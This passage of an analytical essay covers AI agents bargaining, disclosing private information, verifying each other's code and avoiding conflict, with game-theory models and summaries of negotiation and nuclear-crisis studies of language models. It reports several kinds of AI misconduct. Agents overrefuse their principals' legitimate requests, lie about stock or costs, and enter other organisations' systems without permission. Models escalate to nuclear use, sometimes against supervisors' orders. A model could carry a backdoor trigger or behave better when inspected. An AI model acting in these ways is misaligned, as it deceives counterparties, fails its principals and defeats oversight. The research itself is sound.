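Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight despite these possibilities. One is competitive pressure early on. It may take time to build an agent that a rival can inspect, and the rival may spend that time getting stronger. Suppose A redesigns itself while B arms, and B's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A split that follows the odds now gives A 40 units instead of 60, but A could have expected 45 from fighting immediately. A therefore does better to stay opaque even if that makes a fight certain, and B can reason the same way. They could agree to redesign themselves at the same pace, but each would have to verify that the other was keeping to the schedule, which is hard while both are opaque. If the redesign reduced A's chance of winning by less than 15 percentage points, A would do better to become transparent and settle.

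Clifton points out that early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee the conflicts their own reasoning will lead to. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions to merge, and compares AIs reading one another's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Merging utility functions or reading source code would require much better interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a model mean.

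Agents that can inspect each other may also choose not to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, whose ability to make commitments changes over time. Alice wants to follow a sophisticated bargaining strategy but cannot yet bind herself to it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, expecting Alice to see it and give way. Alice can remove his incentive to do this by refusing to look at his commitments until she can make her own. But Bob can also refuse to look at hers, and then each risks committing without knowing what the other has committed to.

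Clifton's remaining reason is that some private information may be too complex to disclose. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running expensive simulations of the agent in different situations. Clifton has in mind complex AGI civilisations in the far future, but Dafoe describes a problem that could arise much sooner. A developer can hide a *backdoor* in a model, a trigger that makes it behave completely differently. In principle a single neuron could reverse the model's goals, and a rival that inspected the rest of the network would draw the wrong conclusions. Dafoe adds that AIs may lack some advantages people have, such as a shared biology, a fairly narrow range of goals and, in democracies, the ability to read each other's newspapers. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects uninterpretable systems and hard-to-measure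 capabilities to cause similar failures of information between AIs and humans.

Competitive pressure and missing capabilities are problems of a transition, so an optimist can accept both and still expect mature systems to be peaceful. The limits on disclosure could be permanent, but parties facing a ruinous war can tolerate much doubt about each other. The objections therefore weaken the claim that agents will cooperate well early more than the claim that they eventually will. But work on conflict would be unnecessary only if the early claim were true, because a war or an irrevocable commitment during the transition could settle the outcome before better tools arrive. Even perfect tools for disclosure and commitment would not resolve incompatible demands.

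### Agents that serve different principals

Current language models seem cooperative, but Dafoe points out that they mostly deal with individual users, so their niceness is weak evidence of how well they would bargain with agents that serve someone else.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents working for different principals in more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, with private documents, tools and instructions from its principal, and could reach the others only by message. The scenarios ranged from shared legal work to contract negotiations between opponents, and the models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues identified 20 kinds of failure in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims,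 and acting faithfully for the principal.

They found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source unless the system forced it to, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. Even when an agent noticed a contradiction, it often did nothing useful about it. In one scenario, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by a certain date. The merchant's agent replied that only two were left and that restocking would take 18 days, although the warehouse held 40. The shopper's agent found a public shipping record that contradicted this and asked for the real stock figures. When the merchant's agent refused, the shopper's agent gave up, and both principals lost a sale they would have wanted.

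The behaviour might be easy to change, since an instruction to verify or an automatic check could catch many false claims about documents and stock. Claims about intentions are harder to check. The study also mentions recent incidents in which agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, which fits Clifton's worry that the capacity for harm may come before the capacity for trust. Its evidence shows which failures occur, but not how common they are. Software did much of the classification, and people checked the important cases. Each model ran in a matching agent framework, so the model's effects are hard to separate from the framework's.

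Agents also differ in how well they protect their principals. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, 75 multi-turn tasks in which an agent takes instructions from a principal and talks separately to a counterparty. In one task, the agent is selling a car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the seller would accept $12,000. It can fail by disclosing the figure, giving in to pressure, hinting that the seller is in a hurry, or being so guarded that it refuses its own principal's legitimate requests.

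Li and Shi compared 13 models on a core set of 36 tasks, each under three system prompts. Nine models failed in under 20 per cent of cases and one in 46 per cent. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54 to 75 per cent, almost always because they refused too much. A prompt with seven rules for dealing with the counterparty cut one model's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent but did not help the three that refused too much. Further training did not remove the trade-off either, as variants that leaked less refused more, and vice versa.

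An agent that leaks its principal's minimum price removes some of the private information that can cause conflict, but only by giving away the principal's position, so few principals would knowingly use it. An agent that refuses everything cannot make the limited disclosures that a deal may require. Li and Shi cite a similar trade-off at Anthropic, which had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to dishonesty and dropped it for Opus 4.8, which was then easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The benchmark's counterparties were all language models, and human opponents may apply pressure in other ways.

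### Bad deals and hard bargains

An agent that pushes for a large share can still be good at avoiding conflict. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measures separately how much value a deal creates and who gets it. Each party's *surplus* is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. The total pie is the sum of the surpluses, and a party's share is its surplus divided by that total.

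| Outcome for A and B | Surplus over fighting | Total pie | A's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to A, 40 to B | 15 and 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 74 to A, 26 to B | 29 and 1 | 30 | 97% |
| 55 to A, 35 to B, 10 wasted | 10 and 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Fight | 0 and 0 | 0 | undefined |

The 74–26 split is lopsided, but it captures all the gains available to A and B, whereas the even-handed deal in the third row loses a third of them.

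Recent models almost always reach some agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including pairs from different companies. A buyer who privately knew the state of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the available value, before accounting for delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution. At the assumed discount rates, the extra time destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the value. Liang and Xu treat those rates as a stress test, so the loss would be smaller where agents can exchange offers quickly and cheaply.

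Stronger models created more value, with the most capable group capturing 98.9 per cent of what was available and the weakest 91 per cent. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Capability predicted less reliably who got the larger share. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, the more capable agents bought lower and sold higher. But Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's best model kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' best models. The patience that the prompt assigned to each agent affected the division most, and a principal can choose it freely.

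Agents do much worse when they have to discover what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated packages covering several issues and agreed 96.2 per cent of the time. Only 0.7 per cent of the deals were Pareto optimal, and the average deal fell 20.5 per cent short of the available joint value. In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on an issue where their interests were compatible, a mistake closely related to the fixed-pie error in people. Agents told to disclose honestly lost almost as much value as those allowed to be strategic, so deception was not the main reason for the losses.

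Other experiments also found that agents often miss efficient agreements. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) gave models 160 buying and selling tasks and counted how many agreements came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier. Claude reached such agreements 21.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 per cent, though Claude's deals were often lopsided. In the contract negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, 73 of 175 valid agreements left joint value unrealised.

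A tough negotiating style does not explain these losses. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 price negotiations in which each of five frontier models played buyer and seller against every model. The model with the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far from its own limit and then made measured concessions. The most accommodating model had the smallest share and the fewest deals as a buyer. Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller models and found it hard to increase both share and deals at once. Imitating good negotiations roughly doubled a model's share but led it to close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then recovered deals but reversed some of the gain in share.

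The tough opening offers worked in experiments where buyers and sellers could still retreat from them. The agents could not bind themselves to a demand, seize the goods or punish a refusal, so a failed negotiation meant only a missed trade. The near-perfect deal rates are therefore weak evidence that the same agents would avoid war. Even a 1 per cent failure rate, which would be tolerable in procurement, would be alarming in a nuclear crisis.

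### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously and chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe action and told only that player.

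| Model | Wins against rivals, no deadline | Wins against rivals, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when each side found the other credible.

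Several disasters followed from wrong predictions. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, often announcing stronger actions than it took. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. This resembles what Clifton calls miscoordination.

It is less clear that the models were fighting against their own interests. Every game had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. No real cities were at stake, either. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The results show that these models can escalate and misjudge each other over a long exchange, but how often they used nuclear weapons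 in the games is a poor estimate of how often they would use real ones.

Better reasoning does not reliably make models more peaceful. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 models found that enhanced reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in simulations, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. In Liang and Xu's trading experiments, by contrast, stronger models wasted less. Unlike a trading agent, which has a clear payoff to maximise, a simulated leader has to decide for itself how much a war would matter.

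The wording and structure of a test also affect the answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the framing, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, mostly threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. If a long crisis involved 15 independent decisions, each with a 1.9 per cent chance of a strike, the chance of at least one strike would be about a quarter.

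Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Such inconsistency makes it harder for agents to avoid conflict by examining copies of each other. If agent A sees a copy of agent B settle in one test run, A still does not know what B will do in the real dispute. A would have to run the copy many times, under many framings, and would still learn only how likely B is to settle.

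## Private information: inspection and conditional disclosure

Running many copies of a rival's agent is worthwhile if what A learns would change its demands. Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 5 or 25 units, A does not know which, and A makes one final demand. The other numbers are unchanged, so a fight is worth 45 to A. It is worth 35 to B if B's cost is 5, and 15 if B's cost is 25.

As before, a demand for 65 is safe. Only the high-cost B accepts a demand for 85. If q is the probability that B's cost is high, demanding 85 gives A an average of

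85q + 45(1 − q) = 45 + 40q,

which is more than 65 whenever q is above 0.5. At q = 0.6 the gamble is worth 69. A takes it, and war follows 40 per cent of the time. Each of these wars destroys 20 units, so the average loss is 8.

If B can prove its cost of fighting, there is no war. A then demands 65 from the low-cost B and 85 from the high-cost B, and averages 77. A gains 8 units on average, exactly what the wars used to destroy. B gains nothing, because each type gets only what it would have expected from fighting.

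Proof can leave a high-cost B worse off. At q = 0.4, the gamble of demanding 85 is worth only 61 to A, so A demands 65 and nobody fights. The high-cost B keeps 35 units because A cannot tell it from a low-cost one. Once low-cost Bs can prove their cost and do so, A can demand 85 from any B that offers no proof, and the high-cost B's share falls to 15. In this case the technology prevents no war and only moves 20 units from the high-cost B to A. A principal that expects to look weak under inspection therefore has reason to oppose the technology.

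### When silence gives the secret away

In some situations agents will disclose everything without any agreement to do so. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as *unraveling*, in 1981. Suppose B's cost is 5, 15 or 25 with equal probability, and A is willing to split the expected gains from peace evenly. If B proves its cost, it gets 45, 40 or 35 units respectively. If B would stay silent whatever its cost, A assumes the average cost of 15 and leaves B with 40. A B with a cost of 5 therefore does better by proving it. Silence now implies an average cost of 20, so A leaves a silent B with 37.5, and a B with a cost of 15 also does better by proving it. Only a B with a cost of 25 still has no reason to disclose, so A can infer that cost from its silence.

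The argument works only if A knows that B *could* have proved its cost. If B might be unable to open its agent to inspection, its silence is weaker evidence. B must also lose little by disclosing, and the toughest type must gain something from it. When A makes a final demand, the low-cost B gets 35 whether it proves its cost or fights, so even a small loss from disclosing keeps it silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a general class of such cases, in which the party that learns the secret takes all the surplus. It finds a wide range of possible equilibria, including some in which the informed party would have been better off with no evidence to show.

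Disclosure may also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a country with a vulnerable point at one of two locations. Inspectors who come to measure its army will also learn which location it is. In the running example, suppose A would gain 8 units and B would lose 10 if A struck the vulnerable location, but A would lose 12 if it struck the other. A would lose 2 units on average by guessing, so it will strike only after an inspection. The low-cost B would then settle for 35 and lose 10 to the strike, leaving it with 25, which is less than it gets by fighting. B therefore refuses the inspection, and the war happens even though B could have proved its cost.

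If B could prove its cost without revealing the location, unraveling would work again. DiGiovanni and Clifton suspect this separation will be hard for AI systems. An agent that has to share its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated parts, may be unable to show how willing it is to fight without also showing how to exploit it.

### Disclosure on condition

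B would open itself to inspection if A were already bound not to misuse what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a later version of the same paper, turn this idea into a game. They call a player's private facts its *type*. The game runs as follows:

1. Each player learns its own type. All players start from the same beliefs about which types are likely.
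2. At the same moment, each player submits a *device*, which is a binding rule with two parts. One part decides whom to show its type to, depending on the devices the others have submitted. The other part decides how to act, depending on those devices and on any types it has learned.
3. The devices disclose types to the players they have selected. A device can withhold a type but cannot fake one.
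4. All players see the same random signal, which lets them hold a joint lottery if their plan needs one, and the devices act.

Suppose A and B have this plan in mind: A takes 63 units from a low-cost B and 83 from a high-cost B, and never strikes the weak point. A's device follows the plan if B has submitted the matching device, and fights otherwise. B's device opens B to inspection and accepts the planned split if A's device matches. Otherwise it reveals nothing and fights. With q at 0.6, everyone does better than under secrecy:

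| | Secrecy, with A gambling | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 69 | 75 |
| Low-cost B's payoff | 35 | 37 |
| High-cost B's payoff | 15 | 17 |
| Chance of war | 40% | 0% |

Neither side gains by submitting a different device. If A demands more, B's device fights and A gets 45. If B tries to hide its type, A's device fights and B gets 35 or 15.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's general theorem has the same structure. They prove that some set of devices makes an outcome an equilibrium if and only if the players can jointly produce it and it gives every type of every player at least as much as that type could secure while the others punished it. Efficient outcomes that meet this condition are therefore always available. The punishers must hide their own types from the player they punish, because a deviator who knew those types might be able to exploit them. Earlier devices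 by Peters and Szentes disclosed types unconditionally, so they supported fewer outcomes.

The result requires proof of types. An earlier theorem by Forges allowed conditional commitments but no proof, so it covered only *incentive-compatible* plans, in which no type gains by pretending to be another. The 63–83 plan is not incentive-compatible, because a high-cost B that pretended to be a low-cost one would get 37 instead of 17. Without proof, any peaceful plan must treat both types alike. A could then get at most 65, so it prefers the gamble, which is worth 69.

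The 2022 paper applies the theorem to an auction in which two firms pay their bids whether they win or lose. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals how much it values the prize, and a firm that values it at 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) expects a profit of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value can stay out while the other wins with a token bid, in which case a firm that values the prize at 0.8 expects a profit of nearly 0.64.

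Some of the assumptions are demanding. The commitments must be binding and legible, and A's promise not to strike has to hold for as long as it remembers the location. The players must also settle on the same plan. A 61–81 plan would also leave both sides better off than secrecy, but if A and B submit devices for different plans, the devices don't match and the two sides fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton reduce this brittleness with programs that check how the others behave rather than whether their code is identical, though the players still need compatible targets. The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, not that agents will reach it, so Clifton goes too far in concluding from it that agents who fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so.

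DiGiovanni and Clifton call the model an idealised standard that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible.

### Secure boxes

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting the idea into practice by placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what the two devices require and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device has withheld from disclosure, the box deletes its contents. The box is not an arbitrator, because it only restricts what information leaves and makes no decisions.

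*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar scheme for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. To solve this, both sides send AI agents into a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see or alter what runs inside. The seller's agent reveals the invention and the agents negotiate. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

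Suppose the invention is worth 100 to the buyer but 40 to an inventor working alone. If the agents split the 60 units of gain evenly, the inventor ends up with 70 and the buyer with 30. Without the protected environment, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40. The agents may make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues cap what the buyer's agent can spend and let the inventor's agent reject low offers. In their model, these two safeguards preserve most of the gains.

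Real hardware can be broken into. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach is detected with probability p and a caught provider pays a penalty C, their formula for the largest secret that is safe is

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and a penalty of 10 units, one provider can protect a secret worth up to 10, while three can protect one worth up to 210. (The paper's final formula fits the case where the thieves escape only if every breach goes unnoticed, though an intermediate step writes the chance of detection differently.) This is reassuring for a trade secret but much less so for a military secret, because a government that controls several of the providers could order them to collude and shield them from the penalty.

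### Whether the inspected agent is the one that acts

B could show A a peaceful model and leave a different one in charge of its weapons. A genuine copy might notice that it is being inspected and behave better than usual. B might have other copies that A never sees, or human officers who can overrule the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show that shared code governs an agent's behaviour. A participant in the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* calls the problem hard and unsolved, and looks for hints in how hostile governments exchange hostages.

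Cryptography now solves part of this problem. With *verifiable inference*, the owner of a model publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that no other set of weights will match. Each time the model answers, the owner can attach a proof that those weights produced the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at least 40 times as long as running the model, and cost about 6 cents. Anyone can check the proof in 19 seconds on a single processor core, without the weights.

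Sable requires the owner to run a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's preferred next token matches the original's 86 per cent of the time. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would together leak a secret model's weights, so the system is suitable for open models but not for an agent with a weak point to hide. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has proved outputs of a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers a single token.

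*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks a model as it runs by testing random samples of the computation, while keeping the weights and hidden instructions secret. It is designed to catch companies that charge for one model and run a cheaper one. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. The check is strict enough to catch a cheaper model, but in a negotiation one changed word can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of scope. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also accepts approximately correct outputs under its definition of success.

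A rival could instead rerun the computation and compare the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which is aimed at agreements between rival nations, shows that a verifier can reproduce the results of standard software to the last bit, so any mismatch counts as a failure. The verifier needs to know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the system processed together. A rival with the weights could also search them for weaknesses, so the check would have to be run inside secure hardware or by a neutral inspector. But trusted hardware, as Song points out, shifts the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

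All these methods verify a computation, but A needs to know what B will do later. Song says that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but does not show which machine did the work. B could therefore prove that its committed model chose peace and then attack on the orders of another system. To prevent this, B's weapons would have to accept orders only from the committed model, and A would have to inspect the weapons as well as the software.

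The proofs also do not show that the model's inputs were true. A proof can confirm that the model calculated a fighting cost of 5 from a set of figures, but not that the figures describe B's real forces. Even accurate test results may not establish the chance of winning a war because, as Goldstein notes, there is no obvious way to derive it from a benchmark score. Conditional disclosure is therefore likely to work first for goods that exist entirely inside computers, such as data, designs and payments, and is much harder to apply to military strength.

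### What language-model traders do with more information

The theory above assumes that agents respond rationally to what they learn. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how language models actually respond. They gave ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, different amounts of true information about the other side. In the main experiments each model dealt with copies of itself, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain. There were three settings:

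- **Trade.** Two agents exchanged units of two resources, each holding more of the one the other preferred.
- **Bargaining.** A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a single item.
- **Auction.** Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, with no chance to revise it.

With the least information, agents knew only their own values or costs. With *coarse* information, they also got a hint, such as which resource the other side preferred or whether a profitable price existed. With *full* information, they got the exact figures. The table shows some of the largest changes and one model whose results barely changed. The bargaining score is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal.

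| Setting and measure | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Bargaining, score from 0 to 1 | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
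| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Grok 4.7's bargaining results fit the theory well, although they look like a failure. With full information it reached a deal every time, compared with 80 per cent of the time with coarse information, but the score fell because the deals became lopsided. When there was time for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97 per cent of the gains if they made the offer and almost nothing if they received it. Similarly, when A knows B's cost and makes a final demand, A takes everything above B's fallback and there is no war.

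In the auctions, full information lowered the total gains for nine of the ten models. Sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so bids fell below asking prices in many pairs that could have traded at a profit. The agents knew each other's exact values but still failed to coordinate because none of them knew what the others would demand.

In the trade experiments, exact figures helped some agents find better exchanges and helped others push for a larger share. In markets where the second trader had more room to exploit the first, full information raised the second GPT-6 Sol agent's gain by 11 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22. With ten resources instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and full information improved the results of nine models.

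In a smaller auction experiment with four models, giving exact figures only to the buyers reduced the sellers' share in every case, and giving them only to the sellers increased it. Keeping an agent's limits secret protects its principal's share, but it also lets the agent bluff. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, which valued the item at 26.6, treated the claim as evidence and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, and both lost a profitable deal. Agents seldom check such claims unprompted, and this buyer had no way to check.

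Erdogan and colleagues supplied the information themselves, so the experiments don't show whether agents would choose to disclose it, or what they would do if they could disclose it conditionally. As in the earlier trading experiments, the only consequence of failure was a missed trade. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting.

One variation, run in 30 of the trade markets, comes closer to conditional disclosure. A third copy of the model acted as a mediator, with instructions to maximise the total gains, and proposed an exchange that each trader could privately accept or reject. For all four models tested, direct negotiation had worked better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator did best with full information, coming close to the maximum possible gains, but did worse than direct negotiation when it had less information. Exact values can evidently improve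 a proposal when they go to someone with no reason to exploit them. But the mediator also had a different goal and different rules from the traders, so privacy may not explain the whole improvement. The experimenters could write the mediator's instructions themselves, whereas rival principals would need a way to verify them.

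## Binding agreements: programs that read each other, and contracts

Even full disclosure does not give agents a reason to keep their word. Suppose A and B have agreed to dismantle their weapons, and each must now decide in secret whether to do it. Dismantling costs an agent 1 unit and is worth 2 units to the other side. The table lists A's payoff first:

| | B dismantles | B keeps its weapons |
|---|---|---|
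| **A dismantles** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps its weapons** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again. Each agent always gains 1 unit by keeping its weapons, so both end up with 1 instead of 2. The game is *one-shot*, meaning they play it once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment can overcome the dilemma but an unconditional one cannot. If A binds itself unconditionally to dismantle, B does best to keep its weapons and collect 3. If B first binds itself, visibly, to copy A's choice, A gets 2 by dismantling and 1 by keeping its weapons, so it dismantles. But if both agents promise at the same moment to do whatever the other does, each promise depends on the other and neither determines what the agents will do. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard's 1971 treatment of the problem let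 only one player at a time respond to the other's choice.

### Programs that read each other

A *program game* lets both players make conditional commitments at the same time. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The players still act only once, but changing one program can now change what the other does.

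The oldest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. If A and B both submit this program, they get 2 each. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to switch.

This solution is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Two companies that build their agents separately would never produce identical code by accident, so they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

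**Proofs.** A sturdier program checks what its opponent will do instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach using provability logic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

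It is less obvious what happens when the program meets itself, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the circle:

1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a short enough proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The proof system can itself verify step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.
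5. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. A later version covers programs with limited resources, which cooperate if the limit is high enough.

**Simulation.** A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's move. If it always does this, it never finishes when it plays against itself, because every simulation starts another one. Oesterheld (2019) solved this by making the program cooperate without simulating anything a small share of the time, say 5 per cent. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, when one program cooperates and every earlier program in the chain copies it. A player who submits "always defect" against this program gets 3 units 5 per cent of the time and 1 unit otherwise, an average of 1.1, which is well below the 2 units from cooperating.

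The next table shows what a player gets by submitting the program on the left against the program at the top:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Identical code | Proof-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Always defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Identical code** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Proof-based** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three pairs of programs are in equilibrium: two "always defect" programs, two identical-code programs, and two proof-based programs. The identical-code program and the proof-based program each cooperate with a copy of themselves but defect against each other.

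Proof-based programs can also defect against an opponent that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about what happens when the cautious program above meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit the cautious program, it defects and gets 3, while the trusting program gets 0. In other cases, an opponent cooperates only because its own search for a proof fails. Proving that a search will fail can take longer than the search itself, so the cautious program may defect against such an opponent.

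Reading arbitrary code has proved much harder than reading programs designed to be read. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants could submit any program and every program received its opponent's code. The top three finishers ignored that code and played at random. AI has since made formal proofs easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues used Claude models to write most of their 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics in about two months. But the programs they analysed are a few lines long, and the researchers say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks. Players also need assurance that the program they read is the one that will act, which is the verification problem from the previous section.

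### Many agreements to choose from

The cooperative equilibria above are examples of a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, the *commitment folk theorem*. With conditional commitments and joint lotteries, two players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. As with conditional disclosure, each player's device follows the plan if the other's device matches, and punishes the other player if it doesn't. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Kalai and colleagues also covered players who may decline to commit and play the ordinary game instead. This matters for rival states, since nobody can force them to submit a program.

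In the weapons game, each agent can guarantee itself 1 unit by keeping its weapons. If both dismantle them, each gets 2, so the theorem supports that outcome. But it also supports a lottery in which both dismantle three times out of four and only B does so the rest of the time, which gives A an average of 2.25 and B 1.5. The same lottery with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, and so is both sides keeping their weapons. In the dispute over 100 units, the theorem supports every split that gives A between 45 and 75. It doesn't determine which split A and B should choose, so mismatched devices remain a danger.

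Competition between programs might determine which equilibrium they reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied a library of eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. They found three groups of equilibria: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both sides cooperate 11 times out of 18. They then simulated populations in which the programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation with the library of eight programs, and 97.5 per cent did with a library of ten.

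This is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target. It is much less informative about dividing 100 units, where A and B prefer different efficient agreements. Rival powers may also have to succeed on their first attempt, without a population's chance to try many combinations of programs.

### When one side is getting stronger

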